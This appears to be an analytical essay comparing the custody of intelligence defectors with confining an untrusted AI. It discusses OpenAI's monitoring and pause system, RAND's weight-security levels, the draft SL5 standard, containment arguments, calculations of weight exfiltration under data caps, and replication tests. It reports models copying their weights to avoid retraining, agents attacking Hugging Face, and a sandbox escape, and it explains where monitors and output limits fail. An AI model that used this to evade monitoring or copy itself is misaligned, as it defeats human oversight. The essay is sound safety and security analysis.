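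The agents keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but these now run in a secured environment, and only authorised agents may communicate with one another. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions. The company intends to keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained what those safeguards would be.

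OpenAI's own tests still found weaknesses in its research environments, which the company says it has since fixed. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities the day before the announcement. OpenAI has set aside computing power for continuous testing of this kind. It now includes the results in its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

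A host could copy the stored web fairly easily. A stored web would give a harboured AI a large library without sending requests to anyone outside, although it would go out of date and could contain pages written to mislead AI models. The testing would be harder to copy. OpenAI used teams of its most capable models to look for weaknesses. A host would need testers about as able as the AI it was holding, and it could hardly use that AI as a tester without showing it where the confinement was weak.

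Anthropic has made a similar change, though less is public about it. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

### What monitors record and who reads it

An air gap doesn't restrict what an AI does on the host's side of it, so the host also needs a record of the AI's activity. The host can record far more about an AI than the CIA could about Yurchenko. It can log each command the AI runs, each file it opens and each message it sends to another agent. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and the host can store that too. Since the host runs the model on its own hardware, it can also record the numbers the model computes as it works.

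The log is useful only if the AI cannot alter it. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, under which platforms should store AI-related logs securely for audits and forensic work. For its fourth security level and above, RAND recommends protecting the monitoring logs built into the hardware.

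No human staff could read everything a busy agent produces, so other software does most of the reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's system, in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). When a detector finds something of concern, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. People become involved only after this automated sorting.

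The arrangement lets OpenAI run a check that takes little compute all the time and reserve the more demanding ones for suspicious cases. Its weak point is the first stage, because cases that the small detectors miss never reach the later stages. A host would have particular difficulty with this first stage. OpenAI can develop detectors using its long experience of its own models, while a host would first have to learn which internal patterns in an unfamiliar model go with which behaviour. It could start by reading the chain of thought, which needs no such study, but it would have no good grounds for believing that the text gave the AI's real reasons.

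The host would also have to choose which AI does the monitoring. OpenAI expects models to carry out most security work soon, including defence against other models. If the host used a second copy of the harboured AI, it would have two systems whose trustworthiness it could not confirm. A weaker model of the host's own would be more trustworthy but might not be able to interpret the material. Specialists could check samples by hand but would miss anything outside them.

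### From an alert to a stop

At OpenAI, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert, which the company aims to issue within half an hour of detection. The system then pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within the time allowed that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule the teams can act without proof of wrongdoing, which is sensible when the evidence may take days to understand. But the pause still depends on people answering the page and being willing to halt expensive work. An earlier statement by OpenAI similarly described monitors that trigger a security response to review the activity and interrupt it. A host could instead have its machines stop the AI automatically on certain alerts. It would get more false alarms, but a host using an AI only for occasional advice could tolerate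 many of them.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI made a broad stop, pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited and safer way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Working out what could safely restart evidently took much longer than stopping, as a significant number of the workloads involving Astra, its most capable model, were still waiting on 18 August.

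Before that summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 7 August it extended the requirement for Astra to every use with tools. A host would do better to monitor every use with tools from the start, since it would know less than OpenAI did about which uses were risky.

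Complete monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. Reviewing the records after an incident adds to the cost. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack. These sums would not deter a state that badly wanted the AI, but the shortage of people who can interpret an unfamiliar model might deter it.

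The host needs controls on the weight file itself, because monitoring the model does not stop an employee from copying the file while the model is switched off.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND published a scale of security levels for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. Its researchers interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one and used those estimates to assign defences to the levels. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

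| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what it adds to protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | Basic access controls, an access log and encryption where practicable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Storage only on servers, with a check on how many copies exist |
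| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage, and access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Isolated storage, and limits in the hardware on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | A completely isolated network, and supervision of everyone who has access |

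A host holding an AI that another state or a leading company wanted back would need SL5, or at least SL4, because recovering a stolen frontier model could well be among a state's top priorities. RAND's definitions give the least assurance at SL5. An SL2 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A state host would already employ that community, which is perhaps its largest advantage over a laboratory.

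RAND's experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A host could limit access this strictly more easily than a company could, because the host would have fewer researchers and no product to maintain.

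### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues try to turn RAND's top level into detailed requirements. Their draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and appeared online in May. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend several years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

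Under the draft, the weights sit inside the isolated network in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas with stricter rules. Any system that needs direct access to the weights, to run or train the model, must be inside an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. This might be unworkable for a laboratory that trains one model across several distant data centres, but a host that only wanted to run the AI would need just one site with enough hardware.

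The enclave cannot be completely closed, because questions have to go in and answers come out. The design therefore includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Weights are very large and most answers are small, so a suitable limit lets the answers through but makes copying the weights too slow to be practical. The limit is in the hardware, so it works even if the monitoring has missed the attempt and whoever is behind it.

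A limit on output depends on the answers staying much smaller than the weights, as the authors acknowledge. A host that wanted large volumes of data from the AI would have to raise the limit, and a small model would need a tighter limit than a large one. The authors suggest reducing output by combining results inside the enclave, or by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves. A host that relied on that reasoning for monitoring would have to read it inside the enclave first. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

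The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the employer also interviews the people with the most access and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Important operations on the weights need approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has inherent limits and that companies may need the government's help. A state can do the full government vetting, but that has limits too. Aldrich Ames was already spying for the Soviet Union when he met Yurchenko's plane, and he was still a CIA officer in good standing.

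The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It concentrated on the work that takes longest, such as constructing buildings and getting manufacturers to put security features into AI chips. The chips on sale lack some of these features, and a buyer cannot add them afterwards. A state that took in an AI in 2026 would therefore have to hold it on less secure hardware than the draft calls for, unless it had begun preparing years before.

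### How much of this confines the AI

The report that sets out RAND's scale deals "exclusively" with theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, where mimicry means training an imitation on the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues go a little further and treat a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its operators intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They say that defences against states largely cover this danger too, but their first version contains no measures designed specifically for it. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the draft's lead author, nevertheless lists containing a loss of control among the task force's aims, to buy time for alignment research.

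The claim that the defences overlap is convincing for exfiltration. A missing network connection stops an outgoing copy of the weights no matter who started it, and the limit on outgoing data works without knowing whether a hacker, an employee or the AI is responsible. Allowing only signed programs to run beside the weights hinders both the AI and a thief.

Other measures, such as background checks, guards and inspections for counterfeit chips, would do little to confine the AI directly because they deal with people or tampered equipment. The two-person rule has some indirect value, because an AI would have to persuade two employees instead of one to help it copy its weights. Vetting might also remove the employees who were easiest to persuade, although it isn't designed to measure how well a person resists persuasion by a machine.

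The overlap is weakest where the AI acts through its answers or on other machines. The draft allows a model in an enclave to design research experiments and have them run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with limited privileges. The weights stay protected, but the AI's code runs on computers outside the enclave. If that code escaped its confined environment, the limit on outgoing data would not stop it from damaging those computers, because a harmful program can be very small. For a laboratory, this is an acceptable risk in exchange for automated research on a model it trained. A host could refuse to run the AI's code at all, or could run it only on machines it was prepared to wipe afterwards.

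The authors expect later versions to deal with misaligned models more directly. Until then, a host that reached SL5 would have strong protection for the weights but would still need its own rules for what the AI may do on the surrounding machines.

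## Three views on how far the comparison holds

A host that took in an AI would probably start from the measures it already uses with defectors. The main ones all have rough counterparts for an AI, but each comparison fails in some respect.

| With a defector | Nearest counterpart with an AI | Where the pair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe house | Isolated machines | A man in a safe house cannot also be somewhere else, but a copy of the weights can leave while the original stays. |
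| Escorts and monitoring | Logs and automated monitors | An escort can see a man walk away. A log can record every command, but a harmful one may look like ordinary work. |
| Papers and money | Credentials (passwords and digital keys) and computing power | A defector struggles to get papers or an income without the host. An AI with network access might steal credentials, and anyone who obtains its weights can supply the computing power. |
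| Resettlement | Wide deployment, in which many people and systems use the AI | Resettlement loosens the hold on one man, but wide deployment can mean thousands of copies running at once. |

Deploying an AI widely is riskier than resettling a defector, even if the host is equally careful about both. The CIA's several hundred open cases involve different people, so a misjudgement about one defector need not apply to the next. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one would misuse its access in some situation, the others probably would too.

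The papers relevant to this comparison mostly discuss AI insiders or containment in general, and none compares a defector with a harboured AI. Their arguments still support three different views of how much a host could learn from its experience with people.

### Custody practice carries over

The most optimistic view is that the methods long used to hold defectors, such as layered barriers, vetted staff and limited access, work against any insider the host cannot trust. Specialists in insider risk come closest to this view, although they are usually thinking of an organisation's own employees and AI tools.

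The case in *I'm Sorry Dave* starts from a definition of trust as giving someone access to things of value. An insider betrays that trust by exploiting his legitimate access, or intending to, in ways that could cause harm. The definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". A rule that limits an insider's access or requires a second person's approval does not depend on a theory of how the insider thinks. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise concludes that some methods for managing human insiders apply to AIs.

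Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, draws a similar lesson from national security work in *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation about controlling AI, and recommends rigorous vetting, continuous monitoring and incident response plans. AI companies have begun to use the same vocabulary. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists agents deployed inside an organisation as a potential insider threat and distinguishes them from public-facing agents, which are more exposed to untrusted inputs. A harboured AI would mostly resemble the internal agents, though it would also read any outside material the host gave it to analyse.

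This view has a practical appeal for a host because good custody does not require deciding whether the source is genuine. The CIA confined Nosenko for years while trying to settle that question. It could instead have kept him away from secrets, checked his statements against other evidence and used the ones that the evidence supported. A host could treat an AI the same way without first working out what, if anything, the AI was trying to achieve.

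The rules about keepers carry over most easily, because the keepers are still people. A host can vet an engineer much as it vets a guard, and it can require two engineers where it once required two guards. Vetting the AI is harder. A host can look into a defector's career and question his relatives and former colleagues. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a set of tests, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, give a reason to doubt the results. They expect that an AGI, meaning an AI with general abilities at or above the human level, would probably try to pass any test it knew it was taking, even if it lacked the property being tested for.

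*AI Insider Risk*, which comes from specialists in personnel security, describes their field as immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security, and says there is limited evidence that many of its methods work. A host that faithfully applied every rule to an AI might therefore be carrying over some that never did much good. The paper also acknowledges profound differences between humans and AI.

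### An AI is easier to hold than a person

A host can pause an AI in the middle of a sentence, copy it, question the copy and then resume the original as though nothing had happened, which the CIA could not do with Yurchenko. The host can also record every step the AI takes, and delete it if holding it becomes too dangerous.

Babcock and his co-authors list what a host would need to use these powers properly. The host should be able to add measuring tools to the AI, rerun it on the same inputs and get the same result. That requires all the system's randomness to come from a known starting number, called a seed. After a test, the host should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state. This fails if the AI could rewrite the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, because something could survive there between sessions.

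For questioning, this would be a large improvement on the safe house. When CIA officers asked Nosenko a question a second time, he remembered the first. A host could ask a hundred fresh copies of an AI the same question, each in different wording, and no copy would have a record of the others' answers. Consistent answers would not prove honesty, since every copy might have the same reason to mislead, but inconsistencies would give the host specific points to investigate.

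An AI also depends on things that the host can physically control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate across the world: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Some of these might be enough on their own for an AI to survive locally. The paper is about what governments should do after they have lost control of an AI, not about custody. But a host starts with control of the data centre, the network and the power supply, so it is in a far better position than those governments.

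### The argument from physical limits

Gruetzemacher argues that defenders should keep a sufficiently clever AI from finding a way around these measures by relying on physical and mathematical constraints that no amount of intelligence can remove. Drawing on earlier RAND work by Geist and Moon, he writes that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system".

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of a RAND report of the same name, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI is still a computation, however capable it becomes. It can do only so many calculations with a given amount of hardware and energy, it cannot extract information that a signal does not contain, and it can affect the physical world only through some physical means. They propose building safeguards directly on these limits, as engineers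 already build security systems from a few well-understood components.

In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan becomes steadily more powerful, from an attacker that can find stored keys to one that can invent new physics. The defenders respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against stray radio signals, and adopting encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

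The one-time pad is an example of a hard limit. Alice adds the key to the message, character by character, to produce the scrambled text. For any other message of the same length, there is exactly one key that would have produced the same scrambled text, and every key was equally likely. The scrambled text therefore reveals nothing about the message except its length. Even with unlimited computing power, AIvan could not tell the real message from any of the others. Most other encryption is weaker in principle because it relies on a calculation taking too long for anyone to finish.

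But somebody has to make the key, deliver it and keep it safe, and AIvan can try to get it from that person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that people offer a way around the mathematics, but argue that it is unattractive to the AI because persuasion may fail and the person may report the attempt. Defenders can make this harder still by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it. For example, if three keepers had to agree and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of giving way, the AI would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The chances may not be independent, though, since one forged order could deceive all three.

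Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should stop working unless systems under human control periodically renew their permission, with the rule enforced in hardware so that software cannot override it. He also wants a physical means of shutting down large power systems, and a restart procedure that needs two people. A host could adapt these ideas by having the computers that hold the AI switch off each night unless two officers renewed the machines' permission to run in person. The AI would then stop if the staff died, fled or disagreed.

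None of these writers claims that containment can be perfect. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer their position as a hypothesis, and expect good safeguards to delay an AI and expose what it is doing, which would give people time to respond. Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into those that are extremely costly to reverse and those that are irreversible, and hopes that better engineering will make some of the irreversible cases reversible. He also describes how an AI might survive a shutdown by splitting its weights among many consumer devices and leaving behind a small program that followed the news. If the program found signs that the authorities were relaxing their measures, it would restart the AI across those devices, though the AI would run very slowly. The host could not pause or delete such a copy.

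*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises the RAND report on the grounds that human attackers have already beaten many of its proposed safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm, crossed an air gap. Attackers can talk people with the right access into opening a shielded room or giving up a key. Limiting the flow of data may not help much either, since an AI may need to send very little. The critique adds that the report's approach seems to assume slow progress in AI, because organisations would have to evaluate their security repeatedly, which could take years.

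Stuxnet weakens the argument less than it seems to, because something still had to physically carry the worm across the air gap. It does show that devices can regularly move in and out of an installation that is nominally air-gapped. The point about small messages is harder to answer, because a limit on data volume that lets through a useful paragraph also lets through a dangerous one of the same length.

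The RAND report and its critic also address a larger task than a host's. The report is about protecting critical infrastructure from an AI that is already trying to do harm, and the critic doubts that anyone could protect every weapon, water supply and power station in the world. A host would try to contain the AI at its source, on one site that the host had chosen and built. The argument from physical limits is probably stronger there, at least while the AI has not reached anything outside.

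### An AI need not leave in order to get out

Other authors give reasons to think that experience with human captives would mislead a host. A safe house is useful because a man who stays inside can do little elsewhere. That is not true of an AI connected to other machines, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

An AI whose connection has been cut can still answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions. This is about as confined as an AI can be while remaining useful, and it is close to what a cautious host would want. They found that even this design presents considerable challenges, and they thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

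They also saw no strong reason to think that AI must stop at the human level, and the argument from superior capability starts from that premise. Keepers design barriers against the attacks they can think of. An AI more capable than its keepers might think of others, and the keepers could not rule this out by testing, because they would test only for attacks they already knew about. The history of human custody is little help here, because it contains no example of a captive far more capable than the organisation holding him. Yurchenko and Nosenko were trained intelligence officers, but each faced the CIA alone, and neither was cleverer than the whole agency.

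Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because this serves its purposes, then stops once it is strong enough to get its way. He accepts that confinement can be useful for a time, but thinks people would eventually have to rely on the AI having acceptable goals.

The treacherous turn is a particular problem for the last row of the table. Resettling a defector after months of good conduct is fairly sensible because his abilities are much the same as when the months began. An AI's opportunities grow when the host rewards it with wider deployment, so its good conduct while isolated would be poor evidence of what it would do with more tools, more copies and more people depending on it.

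The strongest claim of this sort is that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Option control*, an essay about preventing an AI takeover, identifies this as a hypothesis to examine. If it were true, a host would need a second AI of similar ability that it could trust, and a host that had one would have much less reason to take in the first. But gaining a decisive advantage is much harder than escaping a data centre. A host could lose its AI even if the hypothesis were false, so the hypothesis does not settle the question of custody.

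Supporters of this view often cite a role-playing game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran around 2002. He played a confined AI, and another person played the gatekeeper, who had a financial incentive to keep him in. Babcock and his co-authors report that he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out, and that other players later did the same. The critic of the RAND report notes that the gatekeeper sometimes won. These were informal games and losing had no terrible consequences, so they are not evidence of how often a trained officer would give way. They suggest, though, that an AI would not need superhuman persuasion to find a keeper it could persuade.

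The July attack is direct evidence that an AI can act outside its host's machines without moving its weights. The claim that a future AI could defeat any barrier its keepers devised is still a prediction.

### The case for imperfect containment

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy share many of these worries but still think containment is worth having. In 2016 they wrote for research teams that would need to test an AGI before understanding it. They thought earlier proposals for confining a superintelligent AI were too burdensome for any competitive project to adopt, and argued that lighter measures could still reduce the risk.

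They sort containment measures by how much each one hinders the AI's development or use. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, while medium containment noticeably reduces performance or slows development. Heavy containment severely reduces the AI's usefulness, as when its operators let it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light measures were enough for the AI research of 2016, but doubted that these would be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

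One of their examples shows how an AI could break out without wanting freedom. The AI plays Super Mario Brothers and tries only to get the highest possible score. Human players have already used bugs in a Mario game to run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game can store. The AI might do the same, then discover that the program reading the score could accept an even larger number, and break into the computer running the game to supply one. It would then have escaped twice, raising its score each time. OpenAI's agents were similarly trying to solve their evaluations in July. A host that watched only for signs of disloyalty, as it would with a defector, could miss this kind of escape.

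Babcock and his colleagues do not think an air gap is enough. It leaves fewer ways in and out, but does not stop an AI from tampering with the hardware or with the records of its own behaviour. Staff may create connections by accident while working around a technical problem. The AI might also signal to somebody outside by adjusting its calculations to make the computer give off a pattern of radio waves. Babcock and his colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with alarms in the outer layers to alert people while there is still time to shut the AI down.

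This approach resembles the layered custody that insider-risk specialists favour, and it uses the resets and repeatable tests that make software easier to hold than a person. But the authors agree with the more pessimistic writers that conversation is risky. They would not allow an untrusted AGI to have two-way conversations past some level of intelligence, and past a higher level they would handle even its log files with great care. An AI that persuades an operator to help it can bypass several layers at once.

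They also point out that the tests a host would use to find out whether an unfamiliar AI is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. The host would know least about the AI during the first sessions, so it should probably apply its strictest measures then, even though its analysts would be most impatient for answers at that stage. But a host that never relaxed those measures would get little more than multiple-choice answers from a source it had taken considerable risks to acquire.

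### Where the views part

All of these authors would put some barriers around an untrusted AI. They would disagree about how much a host could safely do once the barriers were up, because they would answer three questions differently.

To keep the weights on the host's machines, insider-risk specialists would look first to the people with access to the file, while Vermeer and Heitzenrater would look first to limits that hold even when people fail. Those who accept the argument from superior capability would expect the AI to find a way to move them that neither had considered.

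An AI may be able to act outside the host's machines while its weights stay on them, and it may do so faster than the host can respond. The power to pause or delete the AI is very useful if the host notices trouble early, but much less useful if the damage takes minutes and the investigation takes days.

A host would hold an AI for its answers, but it may be unable to use them without the AI steering its decisions. A two-person rule assumes that the second person will judge the advice independently, and a physical limit on data does not separate good advice from bad. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found difficulties even with an AI that could only answer questions.

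## Whether the host can keep the AI's weights in place

A host can check that a defector is still there by looking in his room. Finding an AI's weights still on the host's machines shows only that the host has its own copy. To learn whether anyone has made another, the host would have to look for traces of copying, such as a record of someone reading the whole file or an unusually large data transfer out of the building.

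When Zaporozhsky returned to the United States in 2010, Russia no longer had him. But a host that seized a stolen copy of an AI's weights would not know whether other copies remained, because whoever held it could have duplicated it for little more than the price of a disk.

### When the AI already exists elsewhere

The host may never have had the only copy of the weights. If thieves took them from a developer, the developer still has the original, and the thieves may have kept a copy. If the AI copied itself onto the host's machines, it may have copied itself onto other people's machines too. The host can then control its own copy, but it does not hold the AI the way the CIA held Nosenko.

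Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mistral, a French company, lists its Large 4 model as open-weight. A host running such a model would gain almost nothing by guarding the weights, unless it had changed them through further training. It would do better to spend the money on controlling what the model does and checking its answers. It would still need to protect the records of its conversations with the model, because an outsider could learn from them what the host was trying to find out. A returning defector creates a similar problem, since he can tell his old service what the host asked him.

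An AI whose weights have been published can also spread without sending them out of the host's machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there. In most successful runs, the agents sent the weights from the first machine. In a smaller share, they found the model on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, although nobody had suggested this. A limit on outgoing data would do little to stop that method, because the first machine only has to send the prompt and the agent's software, which are both small.

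### How long the weights take to send

When a model's weights are secret, the size of the file is one of the host's main advantages. Suppose the model has 1.05 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the time needed to send it. The table shows this time for three files: the full model, the same model compressed to half the size, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a much smaller open-weight model that takes up about 119 gigabytes according to Air and colleagues.

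| File | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 97 days | 27 years |
| 525 gigabytes | 1.2 hours | 49 days | 13 years |
| 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 11 days | 3 years |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume an unbroken connection that carries nothing else. They still show why the draft SL5 standard puts a physical cap on outgoing data. Over a fast office connection, the largest file could leave in an afternoon. At 10 kilobits a second, the transfer would have to go unnoticed for 27 years, and the model would probably be obsolete long before then.

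Better compression weakens the cap. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the file size and every transfer time in the table, usually with some loss of quality. A thief or an AI might also settle for a smaller imitation of the model. An imitation with 27 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 days to transfer under a cap of 10 kilobits per second. But somebody would first have to train it inside the host's network, which takes a lot of computing and should be fairly easy to notice.

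The cap also protects less if the host raises it to get more output. Ten kilobits a second is about 108 megabytes a day, or about 36,000 pages of plain text at 3,000 characters a page. A few dozen analysts could not read that much, so the host could set a far lower limit. At 1,000 pages a day, sending out the full model would take more than 950 years. But if the host began using the AI to produce software, images or large datasets, and let out 100 gigabytes a day, the full model would amount to less than 11 days' output. The sender would still have to disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary work, and if only 1% of the traffic could carry hidden data, the transfer would take almost three years. A host that raised the cap a little every few months, each time for a sensible reason, could lose most of its protection without making a deliberate decision to give it up.

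Limiting how fast data can leave over the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold the whole file. If the drive takes an hour to reach its destination, the average transfer rate is 2.3 gigabits a second, not counting the time needed to fill it. A host that sends large results out on drives has to inspect the drives as strictly as it limits the network.

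Copying the weights is harder for the AI than for an employee with the right access. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model normally has no access to the file it runs from, so it cannot simply duplicate itself as ordinary software can. An agent can get around this only if its tools can reach the storage that holds the weights. The host controls that access, and can run the tools on different machines from the ones that store the weights.

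In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a model instead writes the code and training material for a successor. In principle these could be small enough to pass under a tight cap. But the experiments use models with only about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and start with offspring that learn only to repeat the procedure. To have all the abilities of a frontier model, an offspring would have to learn everything its parent knows, which would mean something close to repeating the original training. Nobody could do that unnoticed on a borrowed server.

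### What the replication tests measured

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the best-known figures on whether AI models could set up copies of themselves. UK AISI built 20 evaluations, called RepliBench, and reported results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

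The 11 evaluations cover four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping the copy there. RepliBench tests, among other skills, whether a model can pass the identity checks that financial services require and buy computing from a cloud provider. UK AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and used simulated payment processors and cloud companies where it could. It tested each part separately, never the whole sequence. A model that cannot do the parts probably cannot replicate, but being able to do them all might not be enough, because the model could still fail to combine them. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would get through all four only about 13% of the time.

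UK AISI also warns that its tasks are simpler than their real counterparts and that the models it tested would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with installing copies of themselves and holding on to the machines afterwards.

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence with newer models. An agent on one machine had to find a security flaw in a web application on another, extract login details, copy a model across and start it running. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 runs, so counting refusals as failures would make its success rate much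 lower.

These two models ran on their developers' machines and could not reach their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights and produced a working replica in 16 of the 48 runs it did not refuse.

The stage at which each run failed is more informative than the overall rates. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, transferred them in 35 of 36. Most of the progress in this family of models therefore came in moving and installing the copy, close to where UK AISI had found models weakest, so the RepliBench figures of 2025 are probably out of date.

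The Palisade targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and each kept login details in places where real applications rarely store them. The agent also knew the target's name, and the target had suitable hardware. The more important limitation for a host is that the weights were on the agent's first machine, ready to copy. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what an AI could do once it could reach the file, but poor evidence of whether it could get the file out of a guarded enclave.

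A host should not assume that the developer has settled these questions. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its third tier of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

### Whether an AI has taken its own weights

The attempts Air and colleagues cite all come from tests. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model took a staged opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Other researchers found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational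 pressure and had access to a server cluster.

OpenAI's agents did not try to copy their weights during the July attack on Hugging Face. Air and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an Anthropic model, Mythos, escaped from a sandbox, also without any transfer of weights. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt to replicate in its own testing up to 2025.

This is mildly reassuring for a laboratory, which can avoid the situations that provoked the attempts. A host would find that harder, because it would have good reason to retrain or replace an AI it did not trust, and the AI might learn of the plan from the documents it was analysing.

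### Theft, escape and the cost of running a copy

For a state intelligence service stealing an AI's weights, the hardest part would be getting the file. The service already has data centres, money and engineers, so it could run the copy soon after getting it. An AI that got its own weights out would face its worst difficulties afterwards, because it would still have to find machines to run them on, pay for those machines or steal the use of them, and keep their owners from noticing.

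The cost of running a model depends heavily on its size. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two Nvidia H100 chips, which cloud companies rent for $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. The smaller Qwen models needed a single A100, at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A model of 1.05 terabytes would need at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. At the same price per H100, those chips would cost between $300,000 and $490,000 a year. A moderately successful criminal gang could pay this. An AI on its own would have to earn or steal the money, then open accounts with companies that check their customers' identities.

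An AI that steals computing power, as the agents in the Palisade tests did, doesn't have to pay for it. But few internet-facing servers have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an AI could break into would probably be the main bottleneck. The server's owner might also notice that someone else was using the expensive hardware. These obstacles are shrinking as capable models get smaller. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is already small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card.

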